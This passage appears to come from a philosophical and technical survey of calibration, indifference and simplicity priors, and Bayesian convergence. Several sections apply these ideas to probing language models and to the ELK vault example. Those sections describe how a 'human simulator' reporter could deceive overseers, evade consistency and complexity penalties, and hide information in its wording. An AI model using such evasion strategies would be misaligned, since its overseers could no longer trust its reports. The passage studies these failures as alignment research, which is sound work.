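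*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart 2021) gives a simple procedure of this kind. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as multiples of 10%. For each one she keeps a running *gap*, the number of rainy days that received that forecast minus the number expected at that percentage. Suppose she has said 40% on ten days, six of them rainy, and 50% on ten other days, four of them rainy. The gap is 6 − 4 = +2 for 40% and 4 − 5 = −1 for 50%.

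1. If some forecast has a gap of zero, she announces it.
2. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive gap and the higher a negative one. Such a pair must exist, because the gap for 0% can never be negative and the gap for 100% can never be positive.
3. She picks one of the two at random, with probabilities that make the average gap zero. Here she says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, since 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.

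The aim is to keep the sum of the squared gaps from growing much. To a first approximation, each day changes this sum by twice the product of the announced forecast's gap and that day's error (the outcome minus the forecast). The table gives the average of gap times error.

| Weather | 40% announced (probability 1/3) | 50% announced (probability 2/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.07 |
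| No rain | 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 | −1 × (−0.5) = 0.5 | 0.07 |

The average is the same whether or not it rains, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing the weather. The average is close to zero because the two forecasts are close together, and a finer scale would bring it closer. Foster and Hart show that a slight variant of this procedure guarantees that the average gap between forecasts and frequencies falls in the long run to at most half the spacing of the scale, or 5 percentage points here.

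The procedure uses no information about clouds or air pressure, and it works equally well on a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions. Foster and Hart say "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the procedure only improves the past record. They add that we should not be too surprised when well-known forecasters are calibrated, though they do not suggest that those forecasters consciously use such a method.

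The procedure depends on learning the outcome after every forecast. Someone who "knows nothing" in this sense still learns whether each proposition was true, one day late. She could not calculate the gaps for questions whose answers she never learns.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster who does not know the true probabilities can also pass many tests stricter than calibration. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves this for any test that passes or fails a forecaster on a finite series of forecasts and outcomes, provided that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will very probably pass. For every such test, there is a randomised forecasting method that is just as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes are.

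Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain the proof as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent had to announce a method for generating the weather, including any use of dice, the forecaster could calculate the true probabilities from it and pass the test. Since she has a good reply to every method, the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that she has a single randomised strategy that works against all of them. The proof shows that this strategy exists but does not give an easy way to compute it. Keeping the test secret does little to stop her, because she can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

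Shmaya extended the result to tests that may take infinitely long to reach a verdict, as long as they belong to the Borel class, which covers practically any test that a person could define explicitly. Foster and Vohra describe several ways around these theorems, each of which gives the examiner something extra:

- The examiner may ask what the forecaster would have predicted if the earlier weather had been different. Some tests of this kind cannot be passed in ignorance, but they can take extremely long to catch an impostor. The questions resemble Nozick's conditions for tracking, which also concern what someone would have believed in other circumstances.
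- The examiner may assume that the forecaster has limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors. To pass it in ignorance, a forecaster would have to factor such numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.
- The examiner may compare forecasters. If one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their track records can identify which. If neither does, both may pass, because Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that several ignorant forecasters can independently produce false forecasts that survive a comparison.

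A proper score such as the Brier score also shows which of two forecasters did better. But a score of 0.25 could come from an ignorant forecaster in predictable weather or from a perfect one predicting tosses of a fair coin. To tell these apart, the examiner would have to know how predictable the outcomes were.

### Checking more subsequences

The constant forecast of 0.5 can fail a calibration check restricted to selected days. Foster and Vohra's survey gives the example of weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, rainy, rainy. The constant forecast is calibrated overall, on the odd-numbered days alone, and on the even-numbered days alone. But it always rains on the days that follow two dry ones.

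*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid 1985) gives a condition under which calibration determines the forecasts. If two forecasters each compute their forecasts with a program, and both are calibrated on every infinite set of days that a program could select in advance from the available information, then their forecasts must come to agree.

Suppose one forecaster's credence exceeded the other's by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days. A program that runs both methods could select exactly those days. The two average forecasts on those days would differ by at least 0.1, so they could not both match the frequency of rain. Since both forecasters pass every such check, their credences can differ by more than 0.1 on only finitely many days. The same reasoning works for any other positive gap.

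This is the strongest positive result about calibration, but it shows only that two successful forecasters will agree in the limit of infinitely many labels. No program is guaranteed to succeed, because another program could compute its forecasts and make the weather contradict them. The agreed forecasts also depend on the information that the forecasters and the checks can use. If rain follows a falling barometer 80% of the time, forecasters who can read the barometer will agree on something better than 0.5, while forecasters without one may agree on 0.5. Dawid accepts this and calls the agreed values objective probabilities relative to a body of information.

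Randomisation weakens the test again because, according to Foster and Vohra's survey, a randomised forecaster can pass every check that a program could carry out, on every possible sequence of outcomes. They distinguish calibration from a stronger property called *merging*, which ensures that a forecaster's predictions fit the outcomes still to come. Calibration ensures only that when she looks back from some distant date, she will find that her forecasts fitted the outcomes.

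### Subgroups and disagreement

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a finite version of this idea, *multicalibration*, in 2018. Their version replaces the infinite sequence with a population, such as patients or loan applicants, and a chosen collection of overlapping subgroups. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every subgroup in the collection.

We can construct such a predictor by repeated correction. We start with any credences and look for a subgroup in which the propositions assigned a particular credence are true at a rate that differs from it. We then shift those credences by the difference and repeat. If the affected propositions are a tenth of the total and their credence was off by 0.2, the correction lowers the overall Brier score by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

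How much a calibration check improves the credences for the ten rainy and dry days depends on which subgroup we check. Suppose we start with a constant credence of 0.5 and check it on the four days when the newspaper has an animal on its front page. Two of those days are rainy, so the constant passes and we leave it unchanged. Now suppose we check the five days when the barometer is falling, four of which are rainy. The constant fails, and correcting it on those days and on the other five produces credences of 0.8 and 0.2. This lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16.

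Calibration excludes more rival credence functions as we check it on more subgroups. If we check only one group that contains everything, a constant credence equal to the overall frequency passes. If we check every possible subgroup, including those with a single day, only perfect foresight passes, since the frequency of rain on a single day is either 0 or 1. That check also needs a label for every proposition. Between these extremes, small subgroups are hard to check reliably. Among a hundred independent propositions with a credence of 0.5, chance alone will often move the frequency five percentage points either way.

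Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein used a similar correction in 2023 to reconcile two predictors that disagree about individuals. If Ann's credence in rain is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.3 on each of a hundred days, the frequency of rain on those days cannot be close to both. If it rains on sixty of them, Ann is off by 0.2 and Ben by 0.3.

Ben has the larger error, so he moves to 0.6, and his Brier score for those days falls from 0.33 to 0.24. The gap between them is now 0.2. If that is still too large, Ann also moves to 0.6, and her score falls from 0.28 to 0.24. In general, if two predictors differ in the same direction across a set of cases, at least one must be off by at least half the average gap. Correcting that predictor's average error always improves its score, so substantial disagreement can persist only on a small share of cases.

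Ann and Ben can settle their differences by matching their credences to the observed frequency of rain, using the record of sixty rainy days, which coherence alone does not supply. The recorded days must also be representative of the days they will forecast later, and there must be enough of them for the frequency to be reliable. Even then, their shared credence of 0.6 does not distinguish the rainy days from the dry ones. If Ann had been more confident on the days when it rained, a correction based only on their disagreement would preserve her ability to tell the two apart, but it could not create that ability if neither of them had it.

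### Language models without labels

Even when nobody can check a language model's answers to provide labels, some credences are sure to be calibrated. In a set of contrast pairs, exactly one sentence in each pair is true, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for every sentence is perfectly calibrated on the set, whichever sentences are true.

If the questions are logically independent, the probe that gives every sentence a credence of 0.5 is the only coherent probe guaranteed to be calibrated. Any other coherent probe gives one sentence in some pair a credence above 0.5, say 0.8. In some possible world, every sentence that gets 0.8 is false, so the probe is miscalibrated there. Without labels or some assumption about the actual world, a probe can therefore be guaranteed to be calibrated only if it has no resolution.

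Researchers who calibrate language models without labels therefore assume a link between the model's confidence and the facts. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo et al., 2025) relies on the confidence of a model that has only learned to predict text, which is often fairly well calibrated. The further training that turns this model into an assistant tends to make it overconfident, so Luo and colleagues reduce the assistant's confidence until it matches the original model's. They use only questions on which the two models give the same answer, because the original model's confidence in a different answer would be misleading.

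This method needs no labels for the new questions, but it relies on the original model's calibration, which came from labels used in training. Developers train that model by using a proper score to compare its predictions with the words that actually come next, so the labels record what people write. If 80% of the texts that discuss some question repeat a misconception, a perfect predictor of text would give the misconception a probability of 0.8, which is calibrated to the texts even though the misconception is false.

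Labels from other questions may help if the model's credences relate to the truth in the same way on both sets of questions. The two reporters in the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator, show how this assumption can fail. They agree on every question that people can label correctly, so they have the same calibration error in every subgroup of those questions.

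## Simplicity and indifference

A person without labels could still adopt a rule that picks one coherent credence function before she sees any outcomes. She could spread her credence evenly over the possibilities, or give more of it to the simpler ones. But the credences she gets from the first rule depend on how she divides up the possibilities, and those from the second depend on the language she describes them in.

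### Equal weights

According to the *principle of indifference*, a person should give two hypotheses equal credence if her evidence gives her no reason to prefer either. Applied to whole worlds, the principle selects the uniform function, the only one that the permutation argument did not rule out.

Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, showed why this function, which philosophers usually write as c†, is useless for prediction. Suppose there are 101 ravens, each of which may or may not be black, so that there are 2^101 worlds. After we have seen 100 black ravens, only two worlds remain, one where the last raven is black and one where it isn't. The function gives them equal weight, so the credence that the last raven is black is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if 50 of the first 100 ravens had been black, or none.

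Carnap's alternative, c*, gives equal weight to each possible number of black ravens. There are 102 such numbers, from 0 to 101, so each has a weight of 1/102, divided equally among the worlds with that number of black ravens. Only one world has 101 black ravens, so it has the whole 1/102. There are 101 worlds with 100 black ravens, one for each raven that could be the exception, so the world in which only the last raven is not black has a weight of 1/(102 × 101). The all-black world has 101 times that weight, so the credence that the last raven is black, given that the first 100 are, is 101/102.

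| Black ravens among the first 100 | c† for the next raven | c* for the next raven |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Both functions are coherent, and each assigns equal probability to the members of some list of possibilities. Carnap thought the principle of indifference leads to contradictions and could not justify either function. He defended c* by its consequences, mainly that someone using it would learn from experience in a plausible way. This is a sensible reason, but it assumes that unobserved ravens tend to resemble observed ones. Someone sure that exactly half of all ravens are black would become less confident that the next raven would be black with every black one she saw, and she would be coherent too.

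The contradictions come from dividing the same possibilities in more than one way. Indifference gives black a credence of 1/2 if the next raven's possible colours are divided into black and not black, but 1/3 if they are divided into black, white and some other colour. Under Laplace's *rule of succession*, if s of n observed things have a property, the credence that the next one has it is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before any observations, this gives black, white and "some other colour" a credence of 1/2 each, which adds up to 3/2.

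Carnap avoided the contradiction by letting the answer depend on the language. Let k be the number of kinds of thing that the language can distinguish, and w the number of those kinds that are black. If s of n observed ravens are black, c* gives the next one a credence of (s + w)/(n + k) of being black. Each extra yes-or-no predicate, such as "large", doubles both k and w:

| Predicates in the language | k | w | After 1 black raven | After 100 black ravens |
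|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A person with ten predicates learns far more slowly about blackness than a person with one, even if neither has observed anything except colour.

### Maximum entropy

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more flexible rule. A person first writes down any constraints she has reason to accept, then chooses the weights that satisfy them and have the greatest *entropy*, −Σ w_i log w_i, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. If there are no constraints, the rule gives the uniform function.

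Suppose her constraints are a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.4 in wind. Coherence allows "rain and wind" any credence from 0 to 0.3, but maximum entropy gives it 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which makes rain and wind independent. Similarly, if her only constraint on ravens is a credence of 0.9 that each one is black, maximum entropy makes their colours independent, so her credence that the next one is black stays at 0.9 whatever colour the first hundred were. To learn from experience, she would need a constraint that connects one raven to another.

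The credences here also depend on how we list the possible worlds. With no constraints, rain gets a credence of 1/2 if the possibilities are rain and no rain, but 2/3 if we split rain into light and heavy.

### From ravens to laws

Under Carnap's c*, observing black ravens raises the credence that the next raven will be black, but barely raises the credence that all ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider a population of a million ravens, of which a thousand have been observed and all were black. A function that agrees with c* for a single predicate then gives "all ravens are black" a credence of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%.

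One remedy is to reserve half of the initial credence for the law that all ravens are black. After 100 black ravens, the credence in this law is about 99%. But Rathmanner and Hutter ask why this law should get special treatment when "no ravens are black" and "exactly half of ravens are black" do not. They propose giving some initial credence to every law that a computer could express, and more to simpler laws.

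### Description length

The *description length* K of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that generates its predictions. A simplicity prior weights each hypothesis in proportion to 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the weight. In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff arrived at a prior of this kind by asking what a computer would produce if it ran a random program. If coin flips determine the bits, a particular n-bit program has probability 2^(−n).

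K depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much, for languages that are *universal*, meaning that they can express any program that any other language can. For any two universal languages L and M, there is a constant b such that, for every hypothesis h,

|K_L(h) − K_M(h)| ≤ b.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in L that runs programs written in M. Putting the interpreter in front of any M program turns it into an L program, so K_L(h) is at most K_M(h) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example.

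The constant does not depend on h, but it may be large. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of 200 bits multiplies the relative weight of two hypotheses by 2^200, or about 10^60. Data can overcome this difference. If one hypothesis gives each outcome probability 1 and the other gives it 1/2, each outcome doubles the odds in favor of the first, so 200 outcomes offset a factor of 2^200. But data cannot change the odds between two hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far.

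Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. For any two languages, the difference in description length per bit of data shrinks to zero as the data sequence grows. But if we fix the sequence first, we can find languages in which its complexity differs by as much as we like, because a language can have any sequence built in as a basic command.

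Sterkenburg also notes that every probability distribution corresponds to some measure of description length. For example, a hypothesis with probability 1/1,024 takes ten bits to describe in a suitable language. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore excludes no prior until someone specifies the language.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a puzzle in 1955 that illustrates this problem. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives a version in which something is *grue* if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and *bleen* if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

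One credence function assigns probability 1 to emeralds always being green, and another assigns probability 1 to their turning blue in 2030. A toy language for comparing their description lengths has two colour words, "green" and "blue". The first bit of a description encodes whether the colour word changes, and the second encodes the initial colour word. If the word changes, 16 more bits encode the date, which is enough for any day in a 179-year period. A second toy language works the same way but uses "grue" and "bleen".

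| Credence function | Length with "green" and "blue" | Length with "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds are always green | 2 bits | 18 bits |
| Emeralds turn blue in 2030 | 18 bits | 2 bits |

In the second language, "always green" becomes "grue until 2030, then bleen", which needs a date. In each language, the hypothesis that needs no date gets 2^16 = 65,536 times the weight of the other. If a person divides all her credence between the two hypotheses in these proportions, her credence that an emerald will be green in 2031 is 0.99998 in the first language and 0.00002 in the second. Examining emeralds before 2030 cannot change either number.

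Goodman points out that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". This is his reply to most people's first objection, that "grue" is obviously the artificial word because its definition mentions a date. Aaronson compares someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" to a programmer whose language has no built-in multiplication, only the function 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

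A long-run guarantee does not settle the puzzle either. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, discusses an observer who has seen a long run of ones and must decide whether the sequence will switch to zeros at some distant point. The relevant theorem in his theory covers both the constant rule and the switching rule, but only once the sequence is long enough, which for the switching rule means after the switch.

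### Choosing the language

Better replies to Goodman all use something from outside logic to choose the language. One is that some predicates are natural and others are not. According to *Ideas Behind Kolmogorov Complexity*, physicists see no paradox because green is a natural property and grue an abnormal one. Goodman himself preferred *entrenched* predicates, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions.

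Both proposals match scientific practice. But "grue" would have predicted the colours of emeralds as successfully as "green" so far, so past success does not favour either word. Entrenchment favours "green" because people have used it, and something else would have to connect their usage to the colour of emeralds after 2030.

Physics might provide a more objective standard. A green detector only needs to respond to certain wavelengths of light, whereas a grue detector also needs a clock. This difference seems the best reason to call green simpler, but it does not follow from the theory of computation alone. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* cites the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, and infers that no physical system defines a shorter measure of complexity. This holds only up to the constant in the invariance theorem, and the two toy languages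 differ by just 16 bits. To choose between them, we would have to use the size of actual detectors and assume that properties with small detectors are the ones that persist.

A related reply appeals to what learners find useful, as Hänni did in suggesting that we search only the features a machine has learned. An animal that tracked dates as well as colours would do extra work for no benefit, so we should expect it to learn green. Tracking dates would help only if emeralds did turn blue.

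### Simplicity inside a learned model

For a probe, the "language" is the model's representation. A probe can read out a feature that has its own direction in the activations with a short weighted sum, but a property that the model does not represent may require a long computation. A penalty on complexity would therefore exclude many of the arbitrary probes that coherence allows, such as those whose outputs match coin flips on a large dataset.

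A preference for simpler probes would often select the most salient feature instead of truth. In the earlier example, the stronger feature had values of 2 and −2 and the weaker one had values of 0.5 and −0.5, so a probe needs weights four times as large to get the same output from the weaker feature. A common penalty in machine learning is the sum of the squared weights, which would be 16 times as large for the weaker feature. If the stronger feature is whether a prompt ends in "Banana" and the weaker one is truth, the penalty favours the probe that detects "Banana".

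This ranking depends on the units of the activations, much as the ranking of green and grue depends on the vocabulary. Suppose we multiply the weaker feature's readings by eight and adjust the next layer to divide them by eight. The model's output stays the same, but the weaker feature now has readings of 4 and −4, which give it the simpler probe.

### When the human simulator is simpler

Christiano and colleagues consider whether a complexity penalty could select the right reporter in the vault example. They imagine that the predictor and the people who judge its answers each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude, must contain the whole human network and a method of reasoning with it, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary that maps each human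 concept, such as "the diamond is in the room", to variables in the predictor.

This seems to favour the translator, especially if the reporter has to answer just one question, because the dictionary then needs only one entry while the simulator still needs most of the human network.

But the simulator's length depends only on how people think, while the translator's also depends on how the predictor works. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits. Translating from a small predictor with concepts like ours might take 1 million bits, so a complexity penalty would select the translator. A much larger predictor might represent a room as atoms or fields, so even counting the people in it would require a long chain of definitions. If translation then takes 50 million bits, the same penalty selects the simulator.

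Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is not very realistic and that the complexity of the physical world is finite. They are more worried about predictors whose concepts do not correspond neatly to ours at any level. Training on human writing adds a further danger, because the model may already represent what people believe. The simulator could then use this representation instead of containing its own human network.

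The simulator might also become longer as models improve. If the people judging the answers had AI helpers as capable as the predictor, the simulator would have to work out what those helpers would tell them. A defender of the penalty could argue that a model knows a fact only if it uses the fact in its predictions, so a translation should not need to be much longer than the predictor and the human network together. But this limit is higher than the length of the human network alone, so the simulator could still be simpler than the translation.

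Christiano and colleagues then tried other penalties, and found a possible way around each:

| The penalty is on | Why it should favour the translator | How a human simulator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation time | The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the translator can look it up | Human reasoning may be quick in the training cases, and looking things up in a huge predictor may be slow |
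| Use of variables that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out the theft before the final footage | What people will believe may be settled before the theft is |
| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | The simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers for any other |
| Inconsistent answers to related questions | A simple simulator considers each video separately | A more elaborate one can choose answers that pass every check people can apply |

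The second row is the least obvious. A robber might first tamper with the camera, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it can predict with certainty that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as either fact is settled will say that the diamond is safe.

They considered the penalty on computation time more promising than the one on complexity, because well-chosen training cases might make human reasoning take enough computation for the penalty to work. They suspected that some dishonest strategy can always avoid the consistency penalty, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth.

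In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault example, offered prizes for further ideas. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main types:

- One type rewards a reporter if another AI system finds its answers useful. A simulator could hide information in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.
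- Another requires similar answers whenever the predictor is in similar states. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning.
- A third compresses the predictor's state so that a reporter can answer questions but cannot reconstruct the footage. The most efficient compression might itself simulate a person and keep only what that person would find meaningful.

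The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the last counterexample may need an unrealistic amount of computation. These counterexamples describe ways a penalty could fail, with no estimate of how often it would. They rule out the guarantee that Christiano and colleagues wanted, but a penalty that fails in some possible case might still work on most real models.

### Likelier true, likelier used, easier to learn

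A preference for simplicity can rest on any of three different claims: that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, that a model is more likely to use simple readouts, or that simple rules are easier to learn.

Mathematics gives some support to the claim about truth. There are infinitely many hypotheses but only finitely many of any given length, and their weights cannot sum to more than 1. So any prior must give very little weight to almost all of the long ones. This is true in every language, so it gives no reason to rank green above grue. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the world is plainly full of structure, and that learning would be impossible if it were not. They acknowledge David Hume's objection that inferring future structure from past structure is itself an induction. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity even explains why Solomonoff's method predicts well in the long run, since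 the proof requires only that every hypothesis in a large class gets some weight.

The argument for simple readouts is that a model's later layers also work largely with weighted sums of activations, so a feature that is easy for a probe to read is easy for the model to use. But the model doesn't necessarily use every feature available to it. In the film-review experiments, probes easily found the word at the end of a prompt, although it had nothing to do with whether the review was positive. Hänni also warns that the directions a probe searches will almost always include some that are not features of the model.

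The claim about learning has the strongest support. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) chose the parameters of small neural networks at random and examined the functions the networks computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, with probabilities that roughly followed 2^(−K) when a standard compression algorithm was used to estimate K. Sterkenburg considers this a useful discovery about one particular bias, which will help when the data happen to suit it.

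A theorem also limits a rule's error in any language chosen before the data arrive. If a rule of K bits fits m randomly drawn examples, then with 99% confidence it is wrong on at most a fraction (K ln 2 + ln 100)/m of the cases from which the examples came. With 1,000 examples, the limit is 0.6% for a rule of 2 bits and 1.7% for one of 18 bits. Simpler rules therefore need fewer examples for the same limit, but "green" and "grue" both have low limits in either language, because the theorem covers only cases like those sampled, and nobody can sample an emerald from 2031. The same is true of the two reporters, because nobody can correctly label footage that deceives people.

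## Agreement with observations

An observation gives outside information about a particular proposition, so a person who uses observations to tell a true account of the world from a consistent invention relies on labels as well as coherence. How many rival accounts the observations exclude depends on her prior and on which propositions anyone can observe.

### The consistent fairy tale

Philosophers raised the problem of rival coherent systems as an objection to the coherence theory of truth. In 1907 Bertrand Russell pointed out that the proposition "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" belongs to some coherent system of propositions. William Stubbs, a historian and bishop of Oxford, died of natural causes, but we can imagine a crime, a trial and newspaper reports that fit the hanging. Russell added in 1912 that a novelist with enough imagination could invent a past for the world that fits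 everything we know about the present. Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, argued in 1934 that anyone who makes coherence the only test of truth must accept a consistent fairy tale as readily as a chemistry textbook.

Laurence BonJour, who defended a coherence theory of justification, answered this objection in 1985 with an *observation requirement*. Some beliefs occur to a person without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour called these cognitively spontaneous. He required a system of beliefs to treat a reasonable variety of them as reliable, and to stay coherent over time as new ones arrive. The traveller who relies on last year's timetable soon fails this test, because she sees no train at the platform at the listed time.

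The requirement excludes many fictions, but not by coherence. Suppose three people each start with a credence of 0.5 in rain, look out of the window and find themselves believing that it is raining. They differ in how likely they think this belief was to arise in each kind of weather:

| | Chance of the belief if it rains | Chance of the belief if it is dry | Credence in rain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
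| Trusts her eyes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Thinks her eyes tell her nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thinks her eyes usually mislead her | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All three are coherent before and after they look. BonJour's requirement favours the person who trusts her eyes, but she does better than the others only if her eyes respond to rain, and the coherence of her beliefs does not determine whether they do.

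BonJour argued that long-run coherence is itself evidence of such a link. If spontaneous beliefs arose at random, they would soon contradict the rest of the system. Twenty random beliefs would all match a system's yes-or-no predictions only about once in a million attempts. This is a good argument against chance, but it doesn't exclude orderly deception, such as the tampered camera that keeps showing a diamond. BonJour replied that such hypotheses are less probable from the start than the ordinary one. Many people would agree, but a coherent prior can rank the two either way. BonJour later gave up coherentism for the view that experience justifies some beliefs directly.

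### When opinions converge

A defender of coherence can accept that observations are labels and still hope that priors stop mattering once there are enough of them. This often happens. A *Beta(a, b)* prior about a coin works as though its owner had already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in n tosses, her credence that the next toss will land heads is (a + h)/(a + b + n). The table compares two such priors with a person who is certain that the coin is fair:

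| Tosses so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(20, 5) | Certain that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 10, with 7 heads | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.500 |
| 100, with 70 heads | 0.696 | 0.720 | 0.500 |
| 1,000, with 700 heads | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.500 |

The person in the last column never changes her credence, because conditionalisation cannot raise a credence of zero. A strong opinion short of certainty changes quickly. Suppose she had given a credence of one in a million to the coin being biased, with a Beta(1, 1) prior over the bias. The 700 heads favour bias by a factor of about 2 × 10^34, so she would also end with a credence of 0.700.

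In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when shared evidence brings credences into agreement. Suppose Ann and Ben see the same endless series of outcomes and both conditionalise on it. Suppose also that Ann's prior gives positive probability to every event to which Ben's does, including events about the whole infinite series. Then Ben must be certain that their opinions will *merge*, meaning that the largest difference between their credences across all claims about the future will shrink to zero.

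The proof uses the ratio between the probabilities that Ben and Ann gave to the outcomes so far. Under the theorem's condition, Ben is certain that this ratio will settle at some positive number. In the coin example, the ratio of the Beta(20, 5) probability to the Beta(1, 1) probability settles near 1.96 if the share of heads settles at 0.7. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, Ben and Ann must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

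Merging with Ben's forecasts helps Ann only if his are accurate. If we replace Ben's prior with the real chances, the theorem implies that Ann's forecasts will almost certainly merge with those chances, provided her prior meets the theorem's condition relative to them. Even a Beta(1, 1) prior fails this strict condition if a coin's real chance of heads is exactly 0.7, because the long-run share of heads is almost certain to be 0.7 and the prior gives that exact value probability zero. The prior's forecasts for the next toss still approach 0.7, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

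Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related result in 1982 about truth instead of chance. It concerns sentences in a language that contains arithmetic and some terms for observable facts. A coherent agent who learns one true observation after another must be certain that her credence in every sentence will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Two agents who give probability zero to the same things must also be certain that they will come to agree. The theorem has these conditions:

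- The agent's credence in a generalisation such as "every raven is black" equals the limit of her credence that the first n ravens are black, as n grows.
- The observations *separate* the worlds, meaning that any two worlds differ in at least one observation that she will eventually make.
- The actual world does not belong to a set of exceptions, to which she gives probability zero.

The vault example violates the separation condition. Suppose the owner thinks the diamond is three times as likely to be safe as to have been stolen by a thief who tampered perfectly with the camera. Both hypotheses predict the same footage, so the ratio is still three to one after a million frames.

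The convergence guarantee still depends on the prior, because the prior determines which cases count as exceptions. Kadane's forecaster, who is sure of rain on odd-numbered days only, is also certain that she will converge to the truth, but her certainty gives no assurance of this if the actual weather is among her exceptions.

### Simple priors and stubborn worlds

An agent can protect herself against some of these failures by giving positive weight to many hypotheses, as Solomonoff's simplicity prior does. Suppose each hypothesis predicts a definite series of outcomes and has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of its description in bits. Whenever the agent gives a credence of 1/2 or less to the outcome that occurs, the total weight of the hypotheses not yet ruled out falls by at least half. This total starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below the weight of the true hypothesis. So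 if the true hypothesis has a 100-bit description, she makes at most 100 such mistakes, however long the series.

The proof assumes that some program generates the actual outcomes. It needs a restriction like this because only countably many of the uncountably many infinite series of yes-or-no outcomes can have positive weight. The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes will occur. If emeralds are grue, the agent may make its next mistake in 2030.

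In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot objected that convergence theorems are an embarrassment for people who conditionalise, because they imply that such people must be certain of success where failure is typical. Suppose Ann is open-minded about the hypothesis that an infinite series of coin tosses will contain only finitely many heads. This means that, whatever the tosses so far, some continuation would make her confident of the hypothesis and another would make her doubt it.

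1. A long run of tails raises her credence above 0.9.
2. A suitable mixture of heads and tails then lowers it below 0.1.
3. Another, longer run of tails raises it above 0.9 again, and so on forever.

On a series like this, her credence never settles, although the hypothesis is false. She gives such series a total probability of zero, yet they are typical in the topological sense, meaning that the remaining series form a countable union of sparse sets. A set is sparse if every finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that no series in the set begins with.

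Simon Huttegger replied to Belot in 2015, arguing that the worry is much weaker if we consider what an agent expects after a large but finite number of observations. Adam Elga noted in 2016 that the theorems need *countable additivity*, which extends the additivity axiom to infinitely many propositions. An agent who obeys only the finite axiom can doubt that she will converge. In 2018 Jessi Cisewski and colleagues questioned Belot's standard for what is typical. In a topologically typical series of tosses, the share of heads swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, so an agent who treated typical series as probable would have to expect that frequencies never stabilize.

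The last reply seems the strongest. Few people expect the world to alternate between runs of tails and mixed stretches in just the way that defeats their own prior. But their doubt is an opinion about the world, and someone with a different coherent prior could reject it. Belot's argument therefore leaves convergence theorems useful to people who already share reasonable assumptions, but of little use to anyone else.

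### Feedback from proofs

The axioms require credence 1 in anything true in every world, including every theorem of logic. No real reasoner can do this, because some theorems take longer to prove than anyone has. *Logical Induction* (2016) sets a weaker standard that a computer program can meet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains this standard using a stock market.

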